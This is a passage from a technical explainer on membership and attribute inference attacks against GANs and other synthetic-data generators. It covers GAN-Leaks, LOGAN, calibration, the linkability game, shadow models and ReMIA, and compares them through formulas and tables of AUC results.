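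The calculation depends on the records being independent. If every pair of scores in a set has a correlation of just 0.01, the AUC for sets of 1,000 falls from 0.94 to 0.68, because averaging can't remove the variation the records share. Correlations like this are likely when the records come from the same hospital or camera.

Researchers now call the approach dataset inference and apply it to much larger generators. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The investigator computes membership scores for the suspect set and for a set of known non-members, then compares the two averages with Welch's t-test. If the suspect set's average is significantly higher, the investigator concludes that the developer trained on it. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) estimates what share of a set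 the developer used, and tests the method on five large image generators.

Pooling amplifies any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to training. In the worked example, two sets of non-members would be just as easy to tell apart as the members and non-members were if their average scores differed by the same 0.071 standard deviations, perhaps because one set had sharper photographs. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) demonstrates this problem using language models and blog posts. In all five tests that it tabulates, the suspect posts were non-members that differed somewhat from the held-out posts, and the procedure wrongly indicated that the model had trained on them.

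## GAN-Leaks: distance to the nearest generated sample

The Monte Carlo attack needs a radius, and a badly chosen one can hide a signal that the samples contain. The full black-box attack by Chen and colleagues avoids this choice by using the distance from the candidate record to the nearest generated sample as the score, as in the worked example with eight candidates. They tested the attack on five kinds of generator, with training sets of 64 to 20,000 records, and reported the results as AUCs.

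### From a probability to a distance

The attack assumes that the more likely a generator is to produce a record, the more likely that record is to be a member:

$$P(\text{member} \mid x) \propto p_g(x)$$

This is plausible, because a generator learns to imitate its training set. But a GAN has no formula for p_g, so the attacker has to estimate it from k samples, g₁ to g_k. Chen and colleagues start from a standard method, kernel density estimation. Every sample adds something to the estimate, and the further it lies from the candidate x, the less it adds:

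$$\hat{p}_g(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-L(x,\,g_i)}$$

L is a distance. The exponential falls so quickly that the closest samples usually dominate the sum. With three samples at distances 1, 4 and 6, the terms are 0.368, 0.018 and 0.002, and the nearest sample supplies 95% of the total. The attack therefore keeps only the largest term. Since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, the attacker can also drop the exponential and the factor 1/k, which leaves

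$$s(x) = -\min_{i} L(x, g_i)$$

The shortcut can change the ranking when many samples lie at similar distances. A candidate with one sample at distance 4 ranks above a candidate with 50 samples at distance 5, although the full sum would score the second much higher (0.337 against 0.018). Chen and colleagues saw almost no difference when they kept more terms. The number of samples mattered more, and they set k to 20,000, the size of their largest training set.

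For tables, L is the squared Euclidean distance. For images, they define

$$L(x, G(z)) = \lambda_1 \lVert x - G(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{lpips}}(x, G(z)) + \lambda_3 \left(\lVert z \rVert^2 - \dim z\right)^2$$

The first term compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second, called LPIPS, compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from each image, and responds to realistic detail. The third matters only to an attacker who can choose the noise z. The squared length of a random noise vector on average equals its number of entries, so this term keeps the attacker's search close to noise that the generator would normally receive.

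The full black-box attack on faces used only the pixel term. This probably weakened the attack only slightly, because when the attacker had the generator's weights, the pixel term alone gave an AUC within 0.01 of the full distance's AUC for all four face generators.

### When a likely output is not a likely member

As with the Monte Carlo attack, a very ordinary record scores high whether or not it was in the training set. Suppose that out of every million generated samples, ten fall close to an ordinary non-member and three fall close to an unusual member. The attack ranks the non-member higher. But if a generator that had learned only the population distribution would put ten samples near the non-member and one near the member, then the GAN over-produces only samples near the member, by a factor of three.

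A local peak in p_g may come from overfitting or from a real peak in the population, and the samples alone can't show which, as van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*. They add that a score based only on p_g depends on how the attacker represents the data. Suppose one candidate earns 20,000 and the nearest synthetic record earns 25,000, while another candidate earns 200,000 and the nearest synthetic record earns 210,000. In plain currency, the first candidate has the closer neighbour. On a logarithmic scale, the second does, because the gap is 5% instead of 25%, so the ranking flips even though the released data are the same. The ratio of p_g to the population density avoids this problem because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

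The assumption also fails for members that the GAN never reproduces, like the member at 0.9 in the worked example. Such members can lower the AUC enough to offset the members that leak. If half of the members outrank a random non-member 70% of the time and the other half 30%, the AUC is 0.5.

A distance computed over all columns can also hide a leak in a few of them. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes such a case with CTGAN, a GAN for tables, and Adult, a census dataset. A record leaked through feature values that identified it uniquely, but the synthetic records were far from it because the other columns dominated the distance.

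### Calibration with a reference GAN

Chen and colleagues noticed that some images are hard for any generator to reproduce and others are easy. They therefore train a second GAN, the reference GAN, on related data that doesn't overlap with the target's training set, and subtract its distance:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = \min_i L(x, g_i) - \min_j L(x, r_j)$$

where the r_j are samples from the reference GAN. Suppose that a plain face, a non-member, lies at distance 10 from the target's nearest sample and 9 from the reference's. A member's face with an unusual hat lies at distance 30 from the target's nearest sample and 36 from the reference's. The uncalibrated attack picks the plain face. After calibration the scores are +1 and −6, and the attack correctly picks the face with the hat.

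They also derived the subtraction from Bayes' rule. Write θ for the target GAN's weights and ℓ(x, θ) for the distance from x to the nearest output of a GAN with those weights. Assume that the records are independent, that all weights are equally plausible before training, and that a GAN produces a record with probability proportional to e^(−ℓ). Training on a set of members then leads to weights θ with a probability proportional to e raised to minus the sum of the members' distances. Comparing this probability with x in the training set and with x left out gives the log odds of membership:

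$$\log\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})} = \log\frac{n}{m} - \ell(x,\theta) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\!\left[e^{-\ell(x,\theta')}\right]$$

Here n and m are the numbers of members and non-members, and θ′ ranges over the GANs that training could have produced without x. The last term, with its minus sign, measures how hard x is for those other GANs. It lies between the smallest distance that any of them achieves and their average distance. If they all give nearly the same distance, a single reference GAN with weights θ_r is enough, and ℓ(x, θ_r) can replace the term. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the first term is zero, so

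$$P(\text{member}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{L_{\text{cal}}(x)}}$$

The derivation explains why subtracting is a sensible correction, but the experiments are far from meeting its assumptions. It assumes that training minimises the distance to the training records, which a GAN's objective does not do. It also assumes that the reference GAN could have come from training on the same data without x. For faces, Chen and colleagues trained the reference GAN on a different collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and for hospital records they used a different design of GAN. An attacker also cannot take the resulting probability literally, because it depends on the unit of distance. A calibrated distance of −1 gives a probability of 73%. Multiplying every distance by ten raises this to 99.995% but does not change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

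A mismatched reference can also create errors, as *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) describes for attacks on classifiers. The attacker's data cover only part of the population, so the reference models may do badly on some non-members that the target handles better, and calibration then raises those non-members' scores. The paper suggests also using the uncalibrated score, because a record that the target fits badly is probably a non-member. With GANs, this remedy would overlook members that the GAN has missed, since they are also fitted badly. Calibration can even lower their ranking further if the reference GAN produces something similar to them.

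van Breugel and colleagues found a case in which calibration hurt. They generated synthetic heart-failure records with a VAE for tables and ran the nearest-sample attack on candidates of whom half were members. Among the fifth of the candidates that the attack ranked highest, 75% were members without calibration and 57% with it.

### AUC by training-set size

Chen and colleagues used three datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used at most 20,000 of these, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. MIMIC-III holds the records of 46,520 intensive-care patients, each represented as a list of 1,071 yes/no entries. Removing duplicate lists leaves 41,307 patients. The third dataset records where Instagram users checked in in New York between 2013 and 2017. It gives a latitude and a longitude for each of 34,336 users at 2,024 evenly spaced times, with gaps filled by interpolation.

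PGGAN, the best of the face generators in GAN-Leaks, starts with tiny images and adds detail as training proceeds. WGAN-GP replaces the original GAN objective with one that makes training more stable. MEDGAN generates patient records. GAN-Leaks left the other two generators, DCGAN and VAEGAN (a GAN combined with a VAE), out of the test of training-set size because their training was unstable on small sets.

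The table gives the AUC of the nearest-sample attack without calibration.

| Training records | Faces, PGGAN | Faces, WGAN-GP | Hospital, WGAN-GP | Hospital, MEDGAN | Locations, WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
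| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | – | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – | – | – |

Whether the AUC of 0.51 at 20,000 faces differs from guessing depends on how many candidates were tested. With 20,000 candidates in each group, the standard error at chance level is 0.003, so 0.51 would be a real but tiny signal. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error is 0.013, so 0.51 would be consistent with chance.

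Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the GAN memorising a small training set and learning general patterns from a large one. The attacker's samples also cover a large training set more thinly, because the attacker always draws 20,000, which is over 300 per training record for the smallest set and one for the largest. An attacker who has the generator's weights avoids this limit by searching for the closest possible output. Against PGGAN, that attack's AUC also fell, from 0.95 at 1,024 faces to 0.83, 0.62 and finally 0.55 at 20,000, so most of the decline on faces comes from a change in the GAN itself. On hospital records, the attacker with WGAN-GP's weights still reached 0.80 at 2,048 patients and 0.67 at 4,096, where the attacker with samples got 0.68 and 0.54. A good part of the fall there comes from the attacker having only samples to work with.

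An AUC of 1.00 is strong evidence of memorisation, because the generated samples are very unlikely to lie closer to every member than to any non-member unless the GAN has retained information about individual records. It doesn't prove that the GAN outputs copies, since a generator that produced a blurred version of each training image could lead to the same ranking.

In *When Do GANs Replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked directly for copies of training images. They trained two larger image generators, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, on faces, flowers and bedrooms, and found that copying depends on the size and complexity of the dataset. They used this finding to build a tool that estimates how many training images a developer needs to prevent copying. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) notes that earlier studies of GANs had found no copying, while its own diffusion models copied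 heavily when trained on small datasets. These results are compatible with the table, because an attacker can identify members of a GAN's training set even if the GAN reproduces none of them, and because the table's strongest results come from training sets much smaller than developers usually choose.

A GAN trained on fewer records can generate samples that lie further from them. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports this for data drawn from three normal distributions. The suggested reason is that the discriminator memorises a small training set and rejects everything else, which gives the generator little to learn from. Aila and colleagues at NVIDIA describe the same failure in image GANs, where an overfitted discriminator makes training diverge. They alter the images that the discriminator sees, and get good results with only a few thousand training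 images. That makes the middle of the table more relevant, where PGGAN's AUC was 0.79 at 2,048 faces and 0.58 at 4,096. Measuring the leak after such a remedy would need a separate test.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on fewer than about 10,000 records very probably compromises the members' privacy, even if the developer releases only samples. Their own results for that case are weaker than this suggests, with uncalibrated AUCs of 0.50 to 0.62 at 4,096 records. Training-set size alone also predicts leakage poorly. At 512 patients, WGAN-GP leaked far more than MEDGAN on the same kind of records (AUC 0.87 against 0.54). Across the 48 tables in Ward and colleagues' comparison, the correlation between training-set size and the best attack's AUC was −0.24, so size accounts for about 6% of the variation.

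### Calibration and LOGAN on tables

The next table adds the calibrated attack and LOGAN's samples-only attack.

| Target and attack | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, WGAN-GP: nearest sample | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Hospital, WGAN-GP: calibrated | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hospital, WGAN-GP: LOGAN | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
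| Hospital, MEDGAN: nearest sample | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Hospital, MEDGAN: calibrated | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Hospital, MEDGAN: LOGAN | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Locations, WGAN-GP: nearest sample | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Locations, WGAN-GP: calibrated | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Locations, WGAN-GP: LOGAN | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

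Calibration raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.84 on hospital records with 2,048 patients, and from 0.50 to 0.65 on location data with 4,096 users. The second gain matters more for privacy testing because a data holder might take the uncalibrated score of 0.50 as proof of safety. Calibration added little against MEDGAN or at the smallest dataset sizes, where the uncalibrated attack already succeeded.

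Chen and colleagues say that their attack consistently outperforms LOGAN on these two collections. With calibration it usually does, though LOGAN was ahead at 1,024 patients (0.92 against 0.89). But the calibrated attacker has reference data and LOGAN's attacker doesn't. When neither attacker has reference data, LOGAN beats the nearest-sample attack on WGAN-GP's hospital records at every size in the table, by up to 0.15. LOGAN had an advantage in that test because its own GAN was also a WGAN-GP, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's design can't count on such a match. Against MEDGAN, a different design, LOGAN did no better than guessing at most sizes.

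With MEDGAN trained on 64 patients, the plain nearest-sample attack had a ROC AUC of 0.78 and LOGAN had 0.45. LOGAN's score is consistent with chance, because with only 64 members the standard error at chance level is at least 0.036, however many non-members there are.

### Faces: the same person, more samples, more access

Chen and colleagues chose the 20,000 training images of faces in two ways. In one, they drew images at random, so one photograph of a person could be a member and another a non-member. In the other, they drew people and used all of their photographs. Without calibration, choosing by person raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.53 for both PGGAN and WGAN-GP and hardly changed it for the other generators. When the attacker had the generator's weights, choosing by person raised the AUC for PGGAN from 0.54 to 0.59.

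The increase makes sense because, under random selection, a non-member photograph may resemble the GAN's samples if another picture of the same person was in the training set. Choosing by person removes those cases. It also fits the usual privacy question better, since people want to know whether a developer used their photographs at all. This design is fairer than LOGAN's test on the ten most photographed people. But several photographs of one person are not independent, so the AUC is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent images.

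The comparison with other attacks, and with attackers who have more access, uses the same 20,000-image setting. Its figures match the version with images selected by identity, which is why PGGAN's AUC before calibration is 0.53 and not the 0.51 in the table of training-set sizes. All the nearest-sample results below are calibrated. The last column shows a plain VAE for comparison.

| Attacker's access and method | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN | VAE |
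|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples: Monte Carlo | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Samples: LOGAN | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Samples: nearest sample | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Control of the noise: nearest output | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Generator's weights: nearest output | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Whole model: earlier attacks | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

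When the attacker has only generated samples, every attack is weak at this size. LOGAN does best on PGGAN and WGAN-GP, even without reference data. The Monte Carlo attack comes last or ties for last in every column. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues set its radius by the median rule, which leaves half of the candidates with no sample inside the radius. Those candidates all tie at zero, whereas the nearest-sample attack can still rank them by distance.

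More generated samples help the attack only slightly. Against PGGAN, the calibrated attack scored 0.51 with 64 samples, 0.54 with 20,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. LOGAN scored 0.51, 0.56 and 0.57 with the same numbers of samples. The scores rise slowly because, in d dimensions, the distance to the nearest of k random points shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−1/d). If faces varied in 20 independent directions, five times as many samples would bring the nearest one only 8% closer, for members and non-members alike. Ward and colleagues found a similarly small effect in tabular data when they released two or three times as many synthetic rows as training rows. A data holder therefore can't make a leaky release safe just by publishing somewhat fewer rows.

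More access to the generator helps the attacker much more. An attacker who controls the noise can search by trial and error for the input whose output lies closest to the candidate. One who also has the generator's weights can compute how to change the noise to bring the output closer. Chen and colleagues tested this search on images the generators had produced, for which a perfect match exists, and found a near-perfect match more than 99% of the time. So when the search fails to reproduce a real photograph, the generator probably can't produce it.

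For PGGAN, the AUC is 0.54 when the attacker has only generated samples, 0.68 with the generator's weights, and 0.91 when LOGAN's attack uses the target's own discriminator. Calibration raises the second figure from 0.59 to 0.68. A developer who publishes a synthetic dataset but keeps both networks private reveals much less about which records were in the training data than one who publishes the whole model.

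Hilprecht and colleagues recommended GANs over VAEs because they had found GANs less vulnerable. The face results support this only if the developer releases the model. When the attacker has the generator's weights, the attack scores 0.94 on the VAE and 0.68 on PGGAN, but when the attacker has only generated samples, it scores 0.54 on both. van Breugel and colleagues, who attacked synthetic tables using samples and reference data, found no sign that VAEs were more vulnerable than GANs.

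### Why poor generators can look safe

VAEGAN has the lowest AUC of the five models when the attacker has only samples, and DCGAN's is only slightly higher. These two models also produce the worst images. Chen and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The FID was 14.86 for PGGAN, 24.26 for WGAN-GP, 35.40 for DCGAN and 53.08 for VAEGAN.

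They suggest that the AUCs are low because the generated images are poor. If a generator reproduces many of its training images badly, the distance to the nearest sample is a weak indicator of membership, because it mostly reflects which images the generator can't produce. In the extreme case, an attack on a generator that produced only random noise would have an AUC of 0.5, but the generator would be useless.

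A model can retain information about its training data even when an attack on its samples has a low AUC. VAEGAN's AUC rises from 0.51 to 0.76 when the attacker has the generator's weights, the largest increase among the four face GANs. Its training rewards reconstructing the training images, and a search through the noise inputs can find those reconstructions even if random samples rarely land near them. At 1,024 patients, the calibrated attack on MEDGAN had an AUC of 0.55 using samples alone and 0.65 using the generator's weights, while LOGAN's attack on the discriminator reached 0.85.

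Later comparisons of tabular generators had similar results. In experiments by Ward and colleagues, the newest models usually produced the best data and leaked the most. The strongest attack on each release had a mean AUC of 0.594 for RealTabFormer (a language model for tables), 0.569 for TabSyn (a diffusion model) and 0.544 for CTGAN (a GAN). GANs may therefore appear more private partly because their data is of lower quality.

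The same experiments tested a calibrated version of the nearest-sample attack that subtracts the distance to the nearest reference record. It runs in a fraction of a second, and the attacker doesn't need to train a reference GAN. Ranked by AUC, it came third of ten attacks on average, with a mean rank of 4.57, and the uncalibrated version came fifth with 4.93. When no false positives were allowed, the calibrated version came second. It is still a quick and useful test, but newer attacks can identify more members. The attack in *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhang, 2024) combines generated samples with known non-members and reached AUCs above 0.99 against several diffusion models trained on faces and on CIFAR-10.

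To compare generators fairly, a data holder needs to consider both the AUC and the quality of the data. van Breugel and colleagues did this for synthetic versions of a California housing dataset, using a stronger attack. They included a very simple baseline, made by adding random noise to each value in the real records. At a given level of quality, the noisy records were less vulnerable than the output of WGAN-GP, CTGAN and PATE-GAN, a GAN designed for differential privacy.

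## Hospital and census tables: attacks on chosen people and on their missing values

The AUCs from LOGAN and GAN-Leaks measure how well an attacker can tell members from non-members on average. A patient whose hospital wants to train a GAN is more concerned with what the synthetic data would reveal about them. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) tested this risk for ten people from a census table and ten from a hospital table. Stadler and colleagues trained generators with and without each person's record, then checked whether an attacker could tell from the synthetic data if the record had been included. The typical people were almost fully protected, but a GAN gave one unusual patient almost no protection.

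### The linkability game

The test, which Stadler and colleagues call the linkability game, is a version of the membership game with the target fixed in advance. The referee flips a coin to fill the last place in the training set, adding the target's record on heads and another random record on tails. The attacker sees the resulting synthetic dataset and says whether the target's record was in the training set. The referee then repeats the game with fresh data and a new generator, but with the same target.

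The TPR and FPR here count rounds of the game instead of people. The TPR is the share of rounds with the target in the training set in which the attacker says so. The FPR is the share of the other rounds in which the attacker wrongly says the same. From these, Stadler and colleagues compute two figures for each target:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \qquad \text{privacy gain} = 1 - \text{advantage}$$

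An attacker who had the real records could look the target up and would have an advantage of 1. The privacy gain is therefore the protection a person gets when the data holder publishes synthetic records instead of real ones. A gain of 1 means that the attacker can only guess, and a gain of 0 means that the synthetic records expose the person's membership as fully as the real ones would.

Neither figure is an AUC, but the rectangle bound relates them to AUC. Since (1 − FPR) × TPR is never smaller than TPR − FPR, the AUC for a target is at least as large as the advantage. This bound is informative only for strong attacks, because when the advantage is below 0.5, it doesn't guarantee an AUC better than guessing.

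### Training generators with and without the target

The attacker in this game uses shadow models, an idea that *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* introduced for classifiers. The attacker has reference data and knows which algorithm produced the synthetic data. The attack on one target then runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws many training sets from the reference data, each the size of the real one.
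2. The attacker puts the target's record into half of them and another random record into the other half.
3. The attacker trains a shadow model on each set and generates a synthetic dataset from it, labelled "in" or "out".
4. The attacker reduces each synthetic dataset to a list of numbers, called features.
5. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the label from the features.
6. The attacker applies this classifier to the dataset that the data holder actually released.

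Step 4 is necessary because a whole table is too large and too variable for a classifier to learn from a limited number of examples. Stadler and colleagues used summary statistics for each column, counts of each value, and correlations between columns. With these features, the attack cannot detect a target whose presence changes only a combination of three columns.

*Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack by Houssiau and colleagues, in which the attacker picks subsets of the target's values, counts the synthetic rows that match each subset, and uses the counts as features. For a 43-year-old widowed farmer, the attacker might count the widowed farmers and the 43-year-old farmers. This attack consistently beat the alternatives that Meeus and colleagues tried.

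### Outliers against typical records

Stadler and colleagues used the Adult census data and hospital discharge records from Texas. They tested two GANs, CTGAN and PATE-GAN, and three simpler generators. IndHist draws each column independently of the others. BayNet uses a Bayesian network, which models each column given a few others, and PrivBayes is a differentially private version of BayNet. From each table they took five records at random and hand-picked five outliers for their rare values.

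The random records had a privacy gain close to 1. *Synthetic Data* reports that CTGAN's gain was below 0.005 for one outlier in the Texas data. The attacker's advantage for that patient was therefore above 0.995, and by the bound given earlier, so was the AUC.

A single rare value can expose someone. Suppose the target is the only person with a certain diagnosis code, and the generator can only produce codes found in the training data. The code can then appear in the synthetic data only if the target was in the training set. If the generator produces it at its true rate of 1 in 1,000, a release of 1,000 rows will contain it at least once 63% of the time. An attacker who checks only for that code gets a TPR of 0.63 and an FPR of 0, even if no synthetic row resembles the patient in any other way. A typical patient has no such value, and replacing one typical record with another among a thousand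 barely changes any count or average.

PATE-GAN leaked in a similar way, although its design is supposed to guarantee differential privacy. The software read metadata, such as the range of each column, directly from the training records, and the guarantee did not cover this step. If a person had the highest value in a column, their record could change the range and so reveal that they were in the training data. Stadler and colleagues had to patch the software to close this leak.

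Ten people per table is a small sample, and Meeus and colleagues object to choosing the outliers by hand. A tester who chooses badly will miss the most exposed people and underestimate the risk. They propose ranking everyone by the average distance from their record to its closest neighbours in the real data, and attacking the people with the largest averages. Choosing targets this way raised the success of Houssiau and colleagues' attack by an average of 7.2 percentage points over the earlier ways of choosing, in tests on two datasets and two generators, neither of them a GAN. But the distance treats all columns equally, so a person with one rare value and otherwise ordinary ones may rank low.

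### One person and many models, or many people and one model

An AUC from GAN-Leaks and an AUC from the linkability game compare different things. Let s(x, S) be the score that an attack gives record x when it has the synthetic dataset S. The two values are

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{people}} = P\big(s(x, S) > s(x', S)\big) \qquad \text{AUC}_{x} = P\big(s(x, S_{\text{in}}) > s(x, S_{\text{out}})\big)$$

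On the left, S comes from one target GAN, x is a random member and x′ is a random non-member. On the right, x is always the same person, S_in comes from a generator trained with that person's record and S_out comes from one trained without it. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) calls the second approach a targeted measure because it compares the actual release with a counterfactual one that differs in whether the target took part.

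The AUC for one person also needs no calibration, because the attacker compares that person's scores only with each other. In a simple case without random variation, half of the population is ordinary and half is unusual. An ordinary person's record is at distance 1.5 from the nearest synthetic record if they are a member and 2 if they aren't. For an unusual person, the distances are 7 and 9. Membership always reduces the distance, so the AUC for each person is 1. But an attacker who ranks everyone together by distance will wrongly rank an unusual member, at 7, as less likely to be a member than an ordinary non-member, at 2. This happens in a quarter of the member/non-member pairs, so the AUC over people is only 0.75.

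Averaging over people can also hide a few very exposed ones among many safe ones, which is one reason later studies look at the ROC curve at low false positive rates. The AUC for one person can hide risk too, because it averages over the new training data that the referee draws for every round, and the data holder will never release those datasets. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person may be an outlier in one sample and have several close neighbours in another.

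They therefore kept the rest of the training data fixed, training half of their generators on the actual dataset and half on the same dataset with the target's record swapped for another. Apart from that swap, only the random seed varied. They tested 1,000 Adult records with Synthpop, which isn't a GAN, and counted a record as high-risk if its AUC in this test exceeded 0.8. The usual test, which uses fresh data in every round, misclassified 94% of these high-risk records as low-risk. With BayNet, it misclassified 73%. The two tests' AUCs for Synthpop differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of all the Adult records, and by at most 0.26.

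The 94% covers only records that the fixed-data test rated high, so it doesn't show how many records the usual test rated too high. But a hospital about to publish a particular dataset needs the risk for that dataset, which Guépin and colleagues' version measures more directly.

| What changes between the cases compared | What the AUC describes |
|---|---|
| The person, with one trained GAN | How well an attacker can rank people using one release |
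| One person's presence and the rest of the training data | That person's average risk over many possible releases |
| One person's presence only, apart from random variation in training | That person's risk in a particular dataset |

### Cost and the attacker's knowledge

Shadow-model attacks need a lot of computing. Meeus and colleagues needed 1.5 to 6 hours per target, so testing everyone in a dataset of 1,000 records would take up to 250 days. They make this manageable by ranking people by distance and testing only those most likely to be at risk.

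A different solution is to reuse the shadow models. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes an attack on tabular generators that scores a whole set of candidates. For each shadow model's synthetic data, the attacker trains models that predict each column from the others, applies them to records of known membership, and notes the errors. A classifier then learns which patterns of error indicate a member. Because the attack produces features for each record instead of for the whole table, the attacker doesn't have to start again with every new target. The attack relies on members' values being easier to predict, so it may miss someone whose presence changes the table without making their own values more predictable.

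A second objection is that the attacker knows too much. The usual attack requires the target's complete record, reference data from the same population, and the generator's type and settings. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) trains the shadow models on synthetic data, so the attacker doesn't need real reference data. Houssiau and colleagues considered an attacker who doesn't know which generator the data holder used. These changes make the attack more realistic but can weaken it.

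The strong assumptions are less of a problem for a data holder who runs the attack to find leaks before someone else does, because the holder knows the algorithm and has the real records. Guépin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the whole training set except whether the target is in it. With the rest of the data fixed, the mean AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.792. Few real attackers know this much, so the result indicates how much information an attacker could find, not how likely an attack is.

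The need for so much data is harder to dismiss. Meeus and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 records but needed 75,000 records in total, and a hospital with 5,000 patients doesn't have that many. The hospital could free up records for the attack by training on a much smaller set. But GAN-Leaks showed that smaller training sets tend to leak more, so the test would exaggerate the risk of the real release.

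### ReMIA: two trainings instead of 1,200

*ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) replaces the usual membership question with one that is easier to test. It splits the available records into two groups and trains the same kind of generator on each, producing two synthetic datasets. A classifier learns to tell these datasets apart and then predicts which group each real record came from. If the generators have learned only the general pattern of the population, the synthetic datasets will differ only by chance, which gives the classifier little help with individual records, and the AUC will be near 0.5.

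The classifier is deliberately trained well past overfitting, until it separates the two synthetic datasets with an AUC of 0.99. The differences between these datasets are small, and the aim is to pick up any that carry over to the real records. Every real record is a member for one generator and a non-member for the other, so the test needs no extra reference data. It needs at most twice as many records as each generator trains on.

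Scassola and colleagues tested ReMIA on Adult, California housing data and a UK census table, using 1,000 training records each time. Three of the generators were GANs: CTGAN, PATE-GAN and ADS-GAN, which was designed for anonymising health data. Each shadow-model attack required training a generator 1,200 times, so they ran it on only some generators, of which CTGAN was the only GAN. They attacked two people per dataset, the one farthest from their neighbours and the one at the median distance. The table gives AUCs averaged over four runs.

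| Generator and test | Adult | UK census | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN: ReMIA | 0.533 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
| ADS-GAN: ReMIA | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.515 |
| PATE-GAN: ReMIA | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.499 |
| CTGAN: shadow models, most outlying record | 0.592 | 0.640 | 0.866 |
| CTGAN: shadow models, median record | 0.542 | 0.471 | 0.518 |

A single run of ReMIA with 1,000 records in each group has a standard error of 0.013 in the AUC at chance level. The average AUCs for ADS-GAN on Adult and on the UK census are clearly above chance, but CTGAN's 0.510 on the California data is not. The shadow-model attacks used 200 test models per run, half of them trained on data that included the target record, which gives a standard error of 0.041. The results for the median records are therefore close to what guessing would produce.

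The attack on the most outlying California record had an AUC of 0.866 against CTGAN, although ReMIA found almost nothing in CTGAN's output on that table. The same attack reached 0.829 against PrivBayes with an epsilon of 10 and exceeded 0.8 against five of the other six generators it was tried on, so the high value has more to do with the record than with CTGAN. One possible cause is column ranges taken from the training data, as in PATE-GAN's software.

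Across all the generators and tables, ReMIA's scores correlated with those of the attack on median records (rank correlation 0.64), but not significantly with those of the attack on outliers (0.17). ReMIA needs little computation to check for general overfitting, but it can't replace a test of the most unusual people. Scassola and colleagues list outliers as a subject for future work. They work for Aindo, whose own generator was among those tested.

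Scassola and colleagues also disagree with Stadler and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic data offers no better compromise between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation. They found that some generators did better than adding noise to the real records. The GANs' low attack scores, however, came with poor data. A classifier could distinguish CTGAN's records from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 on all three tables, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for Synthpop.

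### Inferring a missing value

An attacker may already know that someone was a patient and want to learn their diagnosis. A simple attribute inference attack finds the synthetic record that best matches the person's known values and copies the missing value from it.

A correct guess doesn't prove that the synthetic data leaked anything about that person. If the data shows that most elderly people who take a certain medicine have diabetes, an attacker can apply this pattern to any elderly person who takes it, including people who never visited the hospital. Suppose an attacker guesses correctly for 80% of members and 78% of comparable non-members. The 78% comes from patterns in the population, and only the other two percentage points can come from the members' presence in the training data. Comparing the 80% with random guessing would greatly overstate the leak.

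Stadler and colleagues make this correction for each target separately:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{target in training data}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{target left out})$$

The subtraction removes whatever an attacker could have learned about the person from other people's records. They applied this test to BayNet, PrivBayes and data anonymised by traditional methods, but not to GANs.

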